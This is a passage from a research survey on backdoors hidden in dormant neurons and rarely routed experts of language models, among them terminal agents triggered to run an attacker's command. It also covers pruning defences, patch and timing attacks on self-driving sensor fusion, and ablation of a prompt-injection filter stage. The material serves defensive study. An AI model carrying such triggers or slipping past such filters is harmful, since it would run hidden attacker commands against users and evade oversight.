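The attacks in the previous section begin with the parts whose removal has the largest effect. Someone who can change a model's weights may instead prefer parts whose removal changes almost nothing. These parts are good places for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. When the phrase is present, the trained model repeats the user's mistake almost every time. Without it, the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly, so a tester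 would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

### Why an attacker prefers unused parts

Most people test a model before they rely on it, so the attacker needs its ordinary answers to stay the same. Overwriting a neuron amounts to removing the old one and putting a new one in its place. The effect on ordinary behaviour therefore has an upper limit:

change from the edit ≤ change from removing the old neuron + change from adding the new one.

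The first term on the right is the neuron's removal effect. If it is close to zero, the attacker only has to keep the new neuron inactive when the trigger is absent, and the model will score nearly the same as before on every benchmark without the trigger. If the model relies on the old neuron, the attacker also has to preserve its function.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *ATAAT*. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on ordinary tasks and a backdoor together, the two goals pulled the same weights in opposite directions, and the backdoor often failed to form. One of their attacks avoids this conflict by confining the backdoor to neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary data.

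### A backdoor in seven neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested how few neurons such an attack needs. They call a group of neurons dormant if suppressing the whole group barely changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary inputs, so they measure dormancy by the effect of removal. In an 8-billion and a 27-billion-parameter model, they could suppress 128 neurons at once and stay below their threshold for a very small change.

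They altered fewer than ten dormant neurons in the last feed-forward (MLP) block of models that work as agents at a computer terminal. When the trigger appears in the user's request or in a tool's output, the altered model writes the payload, a command chosen by the attacker. The table gives results for triggers that appeared while the agent was working.

| Model | Neurons altered | Examples used to fit the change | Triggered cases that produced the payload |
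|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 of more than 12,000 in the block | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared without the trigger. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it appeared in 0 of 2,169 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%.

Benchmark scores changed little. On problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, the original 27-billion-parameter model scored 65.8%, and two altered versions scored 65.4% and 65.8%. On 88 terminal tasks, the original completed 41 and each altered version completed 37. A gap of four tasks could be due to chance, and someone who ran only the altered model would not see it.

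A short command can download and run a longer program, so the possible harm depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the number of altered neurons. However, Zeng and colleagues measured only whether the models predicted a harmless test command in recorded sessions, not complete attacks by agents acting freely. The 27-billion-parameter model's success rate also fell to between 26% and 75% when it had to write the command in the formats of the three agent programs they tested.

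The altered neurons were easier to find by inspecting the weights. A detector that looks for unusual weight patterns in the last feed-forward block, without an original copy for comparison, caught 32 of 35 altered checkpoints (saved copies of a model), or 91.4%, and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, or 9.7%. If one model in a thousand on a public site were altered, a detector with these error rates would raise about 106 false alarms for each altered model it caught. The detector has been tested only on this kind of edit, in variants of three models, and an attacker who knew about it might be able to avoid the patterns it looks for.

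### Rarely chosen experts

Larger components can also carry a backdoor of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, several alternatives, called experts, replace each MLP block, and a small network called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BadMoE*, planted backdoors in experts that the router rarely chose on the target task. They altered two experts in one layer, along with the model's attention modules, and left the router unchanged. The trigger was a pair of tokens that the router tended to send to those experts.

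They tested three models on six tasks. On five tasks, the trigger produced the attacker's response more than 97% of the time in every model. On the sixth, classifying the emotion in tweets, it did so between 62% and 93% of the time. Scores on ordinary inputs stayed close to those of models trained the same way without poisoned examples.

The router used the "rarely chosen" experts at very different rates in different models. In OLMoE, it chose the two altered experts for 1.9% and 0.3% of ordinary tokens, compared with an average of 12.5% per expert. In Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, the figures were 20% and 22%, compared with an average of 25%. The two Mixtral experts were not dormant, since they supplied about a quarter of the layer's output on ordinary text. How often the router chooses an expert is only a rough guide to the effect of removing it, which Wang and colleagues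 did not measure for these pairs on ordinary tasks.

### The removal effect depends on the inputs

Wang and colleagues set the altered experts' outputs to zero and measured the effect on triggered inputs. The table shows how many of 200 such inputs produced the attacker's response.

| Intervention | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Zero the two altered experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
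| Zero two other experts | 197 | 198 | 199 |

On 200 inputs without the trigger, the intact models never gave the attacker's response, so removing the altered experts cannot lower the share of answers that contain it. On triggered inputs, removal lowers that share by 98 to 99.5 percentage points.

An average over a test set hides this difference. If a share q of the test inputs contain the trigger, then

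average removal effect = (1 − q) × effect on ordinary inputs + q × effect on triggered inputs.

If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, an effect of 99 percentage points on that input adds only about 0.01 points to the average. The average misses the effect entirely if no input contains the trigger, however many inputs the researcher tests. A low removal effect therefore depends on the inputs tested as well as on the component.

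Removing a component usually makes a model worse, but removing the altered experts makes it behave better on triggered inputs. A researcher who looked only for losses of accuracy would miss components like these.

Even without a trigger, an expert can be almost unused on one task and essential on another. Wang and colleagues chose two OLMoE experts that ranked 55th and 35th by use on general instructions but first and second on summarising conversations, where the router chose them for 72% and 55% of tokens. They planted a backdoor for general instructions in these two experts, and it worked on 499 of 500 triggered inputs. The model summarised as well as one trained without the backdoor. A defender who measured use on summaries would have ranked the altered experts highest.

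Routing ordinary text through the altered experts did not produce the attacker's response in any of 200 cases. The backdoor worked only when those experts processed text containing the trigger. A defender therefore can't expose this kind of backdoor just by switching on each rarely used expert in turn.

### Removing dormant neurons as a defence

If attackers hide backdoors in dormant neurons, a defender could remove those neurons before using the model. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this idea in *Fine-Pruning* on networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The respective triggers were sunglasses, a pattern of noise and a sticky note. The researchers ranked the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activity on clean inputs and removed them one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy had fallen by more than 4%.

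Pruning the least active neurons first reduced the backdoor's success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. Success dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer had been removed. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect on either. Low activity therefore narrowed the search but didn't show which neurons carried the backdoor.

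Liu and colleagues then tested an attacker who expects this defence. Their pruning-aware attack puts the backdoor in neurons the network also uses for ordinary inputs and leaves the dormant neurons as decoys. In face recognition, the backdoor kept working until removing neurons had reduced ordinary accuracy below 23%. In speech recognition, reducing the backdoor's success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier attack.

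Their defense, fine-pruning, removes the dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the network on clean data. Fine-tuning alone can miss a backdoor in dormant neurons, because it barely changes neurons that the clean data doesn't activate. But it does change the neurons that a pruning-aware attack has to use. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
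|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Signs | Original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. This was strong evidence for the defence in 2018, but Liu and colleagues warned that another attack might survive it.

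Some later attacks survived fine-pruning, which removes a model's least active neurons and then fine-tunes it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it against 12 existing attacks on a classifier of small photographs, and seven still succeeded more than 60% of the time. But it stopped a backdoor that used a single neuron in each layer, reducing its success rate from 100% to 0.03%. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar failure of the defense in a model that generates molecules. After the 30% least active neurons were removed and the model was fine-tuned, the backdoor still worked 54% of the time, while the share of valid molecules fell from 97% to 86%.

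Xu and colleagues also tested three pruning defences that do not rely on dormancy, and each left at most two of the 12 attacks above 60%. One adds harmful noise to the weights to find the neurons involved in a backdoor. Another removes channels that can strongly amplify changes in their input. Both assess what a neuron could do under unusual conditions, which is closer to exploitability than its activity on ordinary inputs. But when Xu and colleagues spread a backdoor over many neurons, it still worked at least 84% of the time against all four pruning defences.

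A defender can also compare a neuron's activity on suspicious and ordinary inputs. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for text that acts like the unknown trigger, then weaken the neurons that respond differently when this text is present. In tests on six language models, this reduced attack success by more than 95% relative to the undefended models, while changing 0.1% of the neurons and keeping about 97% of ordinary performance. The method depends on finding a good enough substitute for the trigger. In the backdoors they studied, fragments of the original trigger often worked too, so a substitute may be harder to find for a backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase.

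Removing rarely used components can do too much damage in mixture-of-experts models. Wang and colleagues removed every expert that the router chose less often than average, which stopped their attack completely. But the rating of OLMoE's ordinary answers fell from 5.4 to 2.9 out of 10, and its score for summaries fell from 31.6 to 5.9. Redirecting tokens away from only the least used experts did less damage. It reduced the attack's success to 0.5% in OLMoE, whose answers were rated 4.5, and to 18% in Mixtral, whose answers were rated 5.3.

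Zeng and colleagues point out that this type of pruning would naturally target the neurons they altered, but they leave open whether any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

### Attackers choose the low-ranked parts

The attackers chose where to put these backdoors, so the attacks don't show that components with low removal effects are generally the most exploitable. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, all equally able to carry a backdoor, and every attacker uses one of the 100 with the lowest removal effects. Every backdoor discovered would then be in the bottom 1% of neurons ranked by removal effect.

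A fair test would plant the same backdoor in high-ranked and low-ranked components. Wang and colleagues came close by planting theirs in experts with different levels of use. The table shows average attack success over three training runs for two of the tasks: making the model insult the user and making it misclassify news articles.

| Experts chosen | Insults, Mixtral | Insults, OLMoE | News, Mixtral | News, OLMoE |
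|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Middle of the ranking | 96.2% | 74.7% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Most used | 84.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Random | 80.8% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 98.4% |

Backdoors in the least used experts had the highest success rate in three of the four columns. But those in the most used experts also worked at least 84% of the time, with similar scores on ordinary inputs, and in OLMoE they worked better than those in experts in the middle of the ranking. This fits the earlier finding that ROME could rewrite facts at almost any layer. An attacker with write access can make nearly any component influence the output enough for a backdoor to work, so low use mainly makes the change easier to hide.

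When an attacker only poisons the training data, training determines which neurons carry the backdoor. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies this case in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The poisoned examples kept their correct labels, and the networks learned the trigger with neurons they also used for their ordinary task. Removing the least active neurons, with accuracy allowed to fall by up to four percentage points, left the attack's success rate unchanged in three tests and reduced it by at most 28 points in the others. The tests did not include the fine-tuning that follows pruning in the fine-pruning defense.

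Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found similar sharing in language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, the models had learned to switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text. Three to six heads were on both lists, compared with almost none expected by chance.

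In German, removing the heads shared with the backdoor made the models worse at predicting text, both after the trigger and in ordinary use. In French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. This backdoor only switched on an ability the models already had, and it is still unknown whether harmful backdoors use a model's existing parts in the same way.

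## Attacks on the less important sensor

An attacker who can edit a network's weights can target almost any part of it, but an attacker at the roadside can reach a self-driving car only through its sensors. The camera is the cheapest of these to fool. Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers have needed laser equipment or industrial 3D printers to falsify lidar readings, whereas a printed patch is enough to change a camera image. Detectors also lose less accuracy without the camera than without lidar, so camera attacks are a good test of whether a sensor is safe to neglect when removing it has little effect.

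### Combining camera and lidar

A camera records colour and texture but not distance, while lidar records distance but little texture. In feature-level fusion, one network turns the images into features (numbers that describe patterns in each region) and another does the same for the lidar points. The detector merges the two sets of features, often on a top-down map of the scene, and computes a single list of objects. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the car merges the two lists of objects. Some cars use data-level fusion, which adds information from the images to the lidar points before detection.

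The stage at which a car combines camera and lidar data affects how far errors from a false image can spread. In feature-level fusion, later layers compute weighted sums of image and lidar features, so one corrupted image feature can change every merged value. In decision-level fusion, the lidar detector's list of objects stays correct, and the damage depends on how the car resolves disagreements between the two detectors.

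### What the camera contributes

A detector proposes boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. Precision is the share of boxes that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object, such as cars. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes, and a perfect detector scores 1. Most of the experiments below use nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. *TransFusion* (2022) explains that in nuScenes a box counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, and that mAP is averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and over ten classes.

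Cheng and colleagues collected published scores for five feature-level detectors. Adding cameras to lidar raised mAP by 0.007 to 0.088, but the lidar-only versions used for comparison were trained separately.

Other researchers have measured what a combined detector loses when its cameras fail. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) set every camera pixel to zero for detectors trained on both sensors. The mAP of one, BEVFusion, fell by 0.061, while a version trained on lidar alone scored 0.038 below the intact detector. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, found a larger loss of 0.105 when they ran their copy of BEVFusion without camera data. Without lidar, its score fell from 0.669 to 0.011. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) also reports that fusion detectors find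 no objects when every lidar point is missing.

The measured loss also depends on how the camera input is removed. The TransFusion detector lost 0.069 with black images, but only 0.039 when its developers set the image features to zero. A black image still produces features, which may cause errors in later layers, although the two tests also used differently trained copies of the detector. The method of merging image features made a larger difference. When the developers used two other methods with the same lidar detector, it lost 0.172 and 0.238 without images.

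### Patches on roads and vehicles

Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion detectors through the camera alone, leaving the lidar data unchanged. Their attacker knows the whole model and has recorded the scene or target in advance. An optimiser designs a printed patch that lowers the detector's confidence in the objects around the patch.

One version of the attack puts a patch of 2 by 2.5 metres on the road, seven metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light, to hide any object nearby. The other puts a patch of one square metre on the back of a vehicle ahead to hide only that vehicle. The table compares the results with the camera's contribution for the five detectors that have both figures.

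| Detector | mAP, lidar only | mAP, both sensors | Gain from camera | mAP lost to road patch | Target's score lost to vehicle patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.088 | 37.6% | 69.4% |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.045 | None | 78.8% |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.034 | None | 89.2% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.030 | 57.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.007 | None | 83.3% |

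The road patch reduced mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 in BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 in BEVFusion-MIT, a separate design with the same name. The vehicle patch worked on all six detectors, including PointAugmenting, and lowered the target's average score from 0.728 to 0.156. Cheng and colleagues counted only scores above 0.3 as detections, so a vehicle scoring 0.156 would not have been detected. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

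The detectors that gained most from their cameras were not consistently the easiest to attack through them. The rank correlation between the gain from the camera and the loss to the road patch is about 0.1 if the three unaffected detectors count as tied. For the vehicle patch, the correlation is −0.5, or −0.1 if the loss is measured in points of score instead of as a percentage. With only five detectors, any of these values could easily arise by chance. The most striking case is DeepInteraction, whose camera adds almost nothing to mAP. It withstood the first road patch that Cheng and colleagues tried, but a patch on the target vehicle removed five-sixths of the target's score.

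Removal and attack tests differ more clearly in the sizes of the losses than in the rankings. Cameras account for about 4% of BEVFusion-PKU's published mAP, but a patch in view of one camera removed 57% of its mAP in the attack test. BEVFusion-MIT lost 38% to the patch, while Essl and colleagues' copy lost 16% when all its camera data were missing. TransFusion shows the opposite pattern, losing 6% in its developers' test without images and nothing to the road patch. A patch on the road cannot blank out the images, so this attack can do less harm than removing them.

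These comparisons are rough because the two sets of results come from different tests. The published scores cover many drives and ten object classes, while the road-patch results cover seven classes in 245 frames of a single stationary scene. This is probably why BEVFusion-MIT scored 0.886 on that scene before the attack but only 0.664 in the published results. Switching off the cameras in those 245 frames would give a direct comparison.

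The road attack also has a short range. A larger patch, 3 by 5 metres, cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 65% from seven metres away, 59% from nine metres and 0.3% from ten. In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed the smaller patch, photographed three people near it and inserted the photographs into recorded driving data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data came from the original recording, and the researchers did not test a moving car.

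### Attention maps and sensitivity maps

Researchers often explain an image model with an attention map, a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to its decision. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a map is a poor guide to where an attacker should put a patch, and they define a separate property, sensitivity. For a region A of the image, it is proportional to

max over p of [L(x, l) − L(x′, l)],

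where x is the original image, l the lidar data and p the pattern painted inside A. The altered image x′ matches x everywhere else. L is the attacker's loss, which is low when the detector gives objects low scores. Sensitivity is therefore the most that an attacker could gain by repainting the region, which is the region's exploitability under this threat model.

BEVFusion-PKU detects cars and pedestrians, so its attention map should highlight those and leave the road dark. Painting the road a uniform grey would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly, but the right pattern on the same road hides the people near it. Cheng and colleagues support the claim about attention with heatmaps from a different detector, so comparing the two kinds of map directly for BEVFusion-PKU would strengthen the argument.

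Cheng and colleagues optimise one pattern for the whole image, together with an opacity for each small block of pixels, because attacking every region separately would take too long. They choose both to lower the detection scores while keeping the pattern as transparent as possible, so the pattern stays opaque only where it does the most damage. The opacities form the sensitivity map. Each map takes about 1.2 hours to compute.

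In four of the six fusion detectors, the sensitive regions were mainly the objects themselves. In the two BEVFusion models, they covered the whole scene, including the road and walls. Cheng and colleagues checked their maps of these regions by placing small patches on the road and on pedestrians. The road patch affected BEVFusion-PKU but not DeepInteraction, and the pedestrian patch affected both, as expected from the maps. The check is useful because the maps come from painting all regions at once, so they could be wrong about the effect of a patch in one region alone.

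The difference probably comes from the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models used a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. DeepInteraction, UVTR and TransFusion used ResNet, a convolutional network that mostly combines neighbouring pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. They recommend ResNet as a defence, because models with either network perform similarly on ordinary scenes.

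### When the more important sensor is the better target

Under decision-level fusion, removing a sensor and attacking it can easily give the same result. Suppose a car adds 0.7 times the lidar detector's score to 0.3 times the camera detector's score and reports an object if the total exceeds 0.5. Both detectors give a real pedestrian 0.9. If an attacker forces the camera score to 0, the total is 0.63 and the car still reports the pedestrian. If the attacker forces the lidar score to 0, the total is 0.27 and the car misses the pedestrian. Removing either sensor has the same effect as attacking it this way if the missing score counts as 0. Lidar is also the better target for inventing an object, because when the other detector's score is 0, a false lidar score of 1 raises the total to 0.7, while a false camera score of 1 raises it only to 0.3.

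Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kind of weighting explains a successful lidar attack on Apollo, Baidu's driving system. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes the attack, which adds a few tens of false lidar points in line with a real object and needs no knowledge of the detector. The attack also defeated feature-level fusion, so a heavier weight on lidar cannot be the only reason it works.

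Lidar was also the more vulnerable sensor in an attack on timing. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker inside the car's network who makes the car combine a current reading from one sensor with an old one from another. Delaying lidar by one frame cut a BEVFusion detector's average precision for cars by 65.6%, while delaying the cameras cut it by 7.4%. In MVXNet, an older detector, the lidar delay cut this precision by 88.5% and the camera delay had almost no effect.

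This matches the order found by removing sensors, as expected from the earlier argument about an attacker's reach. A delayed reading is still genuine, so the attacker can move each sensor's output only about as far as it normally varies. A designed patch has no such limit. Cheng and colleagues' road patch cut BEVFusion-MIT's average precision for cars by 48.1%, several times the loss that Shahriar and colleagues found from delaying the cameras.

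Testing one sensor at a time would also miss the combined effect of delays. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both of BEVFusion's sensors by one frame, average precision for cars fell by 89.2%. In a system that tracks cars over time, the cameras were the more vulnerable sensor, and a three-frame delay reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that tracking relies more on cameras, but they infer this from the attack itself, so it is not independent evidence that importance predicts exploitability.

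Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, reached a similar result for cars that combine cameras with radar instead of lidar, in which the camera is the dominant sensor. They blurred or distorted images from the front camera and, in separate tests, deleted radar points, added false ones or falsified their distances. The table shows mAP for the two object detectors they tested. The camera and radar tests start from different scores, so each result is comparable only with its own starting score.

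| Test | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tests: no attack | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Strongest Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 |
| Strongest vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Strongest median blur | 0.271 | 0.353 |
| Radar tests: no attack | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| 70% of points deleted | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| False points added, equal to 50% of the originals | 0.372 | 0.537 |
| Distance errors of 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |

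The camera attacks reduced both detectors' mAP by about a quarter, while the worst radar attacks reduced it by 4% and 8%. For one system that estimates distances, blurring the images multiplied the average error by about five, whereas the largest radar errors raised it by only 13%.

Importance and exploitability unsurprisingly agree here, because the camera attacks are close to removal. Under different blurs, the score levels off at nearly the same value, which suggests that the front camera then contributes almost nothing. A blur can destroy information, but Zhou and colleagues did not design it to insert chosen false information, as a patch does. The radar tests come closer to comparing removal with attack on the same sensor. In CRN, false distances did almost three times as much harm as deleting 70% of the points, although deleting all of them might do more.

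Zhou and colleagues attribute the small radar losses partly to filters in the detectors that discard radar points not matching an object already found in the image and give little weight to uncertain points. An attacker who knew how the filters worked might place false points that get through. The study did not test such an attacker, so it does not show that radar is safe.

### Whether a second sensor makes attacks harder

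Engineers often combine sensors partly for security, because they assume one sensor can expose errors in another. Wang, Wu and colleagues found support for this in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020). They trained detectors to draw two-dimensional boxes on camera images, using the camera, lidar or both. The camera was the more important sensor in this task. A detector using only the camera scored 0.322, compared with 0.238 for lidar alone and 0.361 for a detector that merged the data from both at its input.

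When Wang and colleagues attacked one sensor, the fusion detectors usually kept more of their accuracy than a detector that used only that sensor. The advantage was largest for attacks on the whole image and for attacks on lidar. This is consistent with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who showed that fusion detectors are vulnerable to attacks through the camera. Their vehicle patch lowered the target's score by 90% in a camera-only detector and by 79% on average in the fusion detectors.

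The comparison changes when the alternative is lidar alone. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an object that hides a vehicle from detection when placed on its roof. They simulated the object's appearance in both sensors but could optimise it against either sensor's part of the network. The table shows the share of previously detected vehicles that the object hid in two driving datasets.

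| Detector and attack | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only, object optimised against lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Both sensors, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Both sensors, object optimised against lidar | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Both sensors, object optimised against camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Both sensors, object optimised against both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding the camera protected the detector against an attacker who could target only lidar, but it also gave attackers a second sensor to target. On KITTI, the best attack hid about as many vehicles from the combined detector as from the lidar-only one, and on XENITH it hid almost twice as many.

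A sensor's vulnerability also depends on how the detector represents that sensor's data. Wang and colleagues found that lidar was the more vulnerable sensor in AVOD, a fusion detector that converts lidar points into an overhead map, which preserves small shifts in the points. Their own detectors converted the points into a depth image, which smoothed out some of the shifts. These detectors resisted lidar attacks better than AVOD did.

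Defending only the sensor that seems weaker can backfire. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training on one sensor at a time, adding attacked examples to the training data. Training against image attacks generally made the detectors easier to attack through lidar, and vice versa. Training against attacks on whole images also cut one detector's score on unattacked data from 0.361 to 0.200. Adversarial training on both sensors together avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

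Tu and colleagues had more success by training against their rooftop object, which appears in both sensors. Together, this training and filtering noise from image features reduced the share of hidden vehicles on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%, while average precision on ordinary scenes fell by less than one percentage point. They trained and tested the defence on the same kind of object, and they warn that it may not work against other attacks.

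## Switching off one stage of a defence

Developers of AI agents often have to decide which parts of a layered filter most need protection, and they usually have only removal scores to guide them. These filters defend against prompt injection, in which a language model receives an attacker's hidden instructions in the same stream as its user's request. The model can't reliably tell the two apart, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

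Checking every input with a large model would be slow and expensive. Many filters, including the BARBICAN gateway described earlier, therefore use inexpensive checks for the obvious cases and send only uncertain inputs to a more expensive stage. Rules elsewhere in the filter determine how that stage's verdicts affect the outcome. If the stage leaves an input unresolved, a fail-closed filter blocks it.

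### Four operations on one stage

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran BARBICAN on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The intact gateway blocked 10,084 of the 12,500 attacks (80.7%) and 520 of the harmless prompts (4.2%). Its earlier stages sent 7,453 uncertain prompts to the arbitration stage, a small neural network that labels each prompt malicious or benign.

Researchers use the term "ablation" for deleting or substituting such a stage, and also for two other operations, repair and transplant. Repair corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else, while transplant puts a different classifier in its place. The table shows what each of the four operations did to BARBICAN's arbitration stage.

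| Operation | Decisions changed | Change in attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, fail open | 674 | −673 |
| Deletion, fail closed | 135 | −135 |
| Deletion, gateway's own fallback | 12 | +12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 | +12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | 140 | −140 |
| Repair | 55 | −41 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 | +8 |

In the fail-open test, the gateway treated all 7,453 uncertain prompts as allowed. A later check for signs of risk blocked 6,767 of them, and the other 686 got through, including the 12 attacks that the intact gateway had also let through. In the fail-closed test, the prompts stayed in review without a verdict, and the gateway's rules released some of them. The gateway's fallback treats a missing verdict as "malicious", so it gives the same result as the first substitution.

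### How much a verdict can change

The substitutions show that the stage's verdicts can affect at most 152 of the 25,000 decisions. This is because BARBICAN blocks a prompt after a "malicious" verdict, and after a "benign" verdict its fail-closed default still blocks the prompt unless further conditions are met.

Suppose 100 requests reach a stage like this, 95 of them attacks and 5 harmless. A benign verdict can release only requests that use a read-only tool, which six of the attacks and two of the harmless requests do.

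| Version of the stage | Attacks released | Harmless requests released | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "malicious" | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Always "benign" | 6 | 2 | 91 |
| Perfect classifier | 0 | 2 | 97 |
| Switched off, everything let through | 95 | 5 | 5 |

The filter blocks the other 92 requests whatever the classifier's verdict, so a classifier can change at most eight decisions. A perfect classifier makes only two more correct decisions than a stage that always answers "malicious". Letting every request through changes many more decisions because it also bypasses the rule about read-only tools.

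Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş state the general result in terms of the admissible set A, which contains the inputs that reach the stage and that a benign verdict can release. An input outside A is blocked whichever verdict the stage gives, so replacing one set of verdicts with another can change at most |A| decisions, where |A| is the number of inputs in A. The largest possible gain in correct decisions over always answering "malicious" is the number of harmless inputs in A. The result assumes that the release rules use only the verdict and not the classifier's confidence, that the stage does not affect decisions on inputs that never reach it, and that one decision does not influence later ones. BARBICAN has one rule that depends on users' past behaviour, but it changed at most one decision in the tests of this stage.

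A tester can find the admissible set by fixing the stage's verdict at "benign" and counting the prompts that get through. In BARBICAN, 152 prompts got through and all were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than a stage that always answered "malicious".

### Better classifiers in the same position

The repair and the transplant confirm this limit. The arbitration stage had been splitting its input incorrectly because it used a setting meant for another family of models. Before the repair, it scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. After the repair, this rose to 86%, but the gateway as a whole detected 41 fewer attacks. The repaired stage labelled more prompts "benign", and all the additional prompts it released were attacks.

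The transplanted classifier, Prompt Guard 2, ranked attacks above harmless prompts 92% of the time. It correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts "benign", and the gateway released none of them. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş instead put the same classifier in an earlier stage, which helps decide what goes to arbitration, it changed 1,015 decisions, 577 for the better and 438 for the worse.

The limit also depends on the rest of the gateway. When Prompt Guard 2 was already in the earlier stage, also using it for arbitration changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The new scores from the earlier stage had opened a release route that the original gateway never used. A stage whose verdicts hardly matter can therefore become important after a different stage is updated.

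A test of the classifier alone cannot reveal that its verdicts have no effect. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated 42 filters with the release rule closed, so a benign verdict released nothing. An automatic test based on pinned verdicts detected the fault in all 42, a comparison of overall accuracy detected it in 20, and a test of the classifier alone detected it in none.

### An attacker who controls the verdict

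Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measure only what a stage contributes, so the inference from their results to exploitability is this report's own. Suppose an attacker who wants malicious prompts to get through can choose the arbitration stage's verdict on every prompt, but cannot change the routing, the release rules or any other part of the gateway. Only a benign verdict can release a prompt, so the attacker's best option is to return "benign" every time. The gateway then loses 140 detections, compared with 673 when the stage fails open, so the loss from removing the stage overstates what an attacker could gain by controlling it.

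This does not contradict the earlier result that exploitability is at least as large as the removal effect, because that result applies only when the attacker can reproduce the removal. Fail-open deletion changes the prompts' status from "in review" to "allowed", which no verdict can do. Fail-closed deletion leaves them in review and loses 135 detections, fewer than the attacker's 140, as the theory predicts.

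An attacker who instead wants to block harmless requests would gain nothing by forcing the verdict to always be "malicious", because the intact gateway already blocks all 237 harmless prompts that reach the stage.

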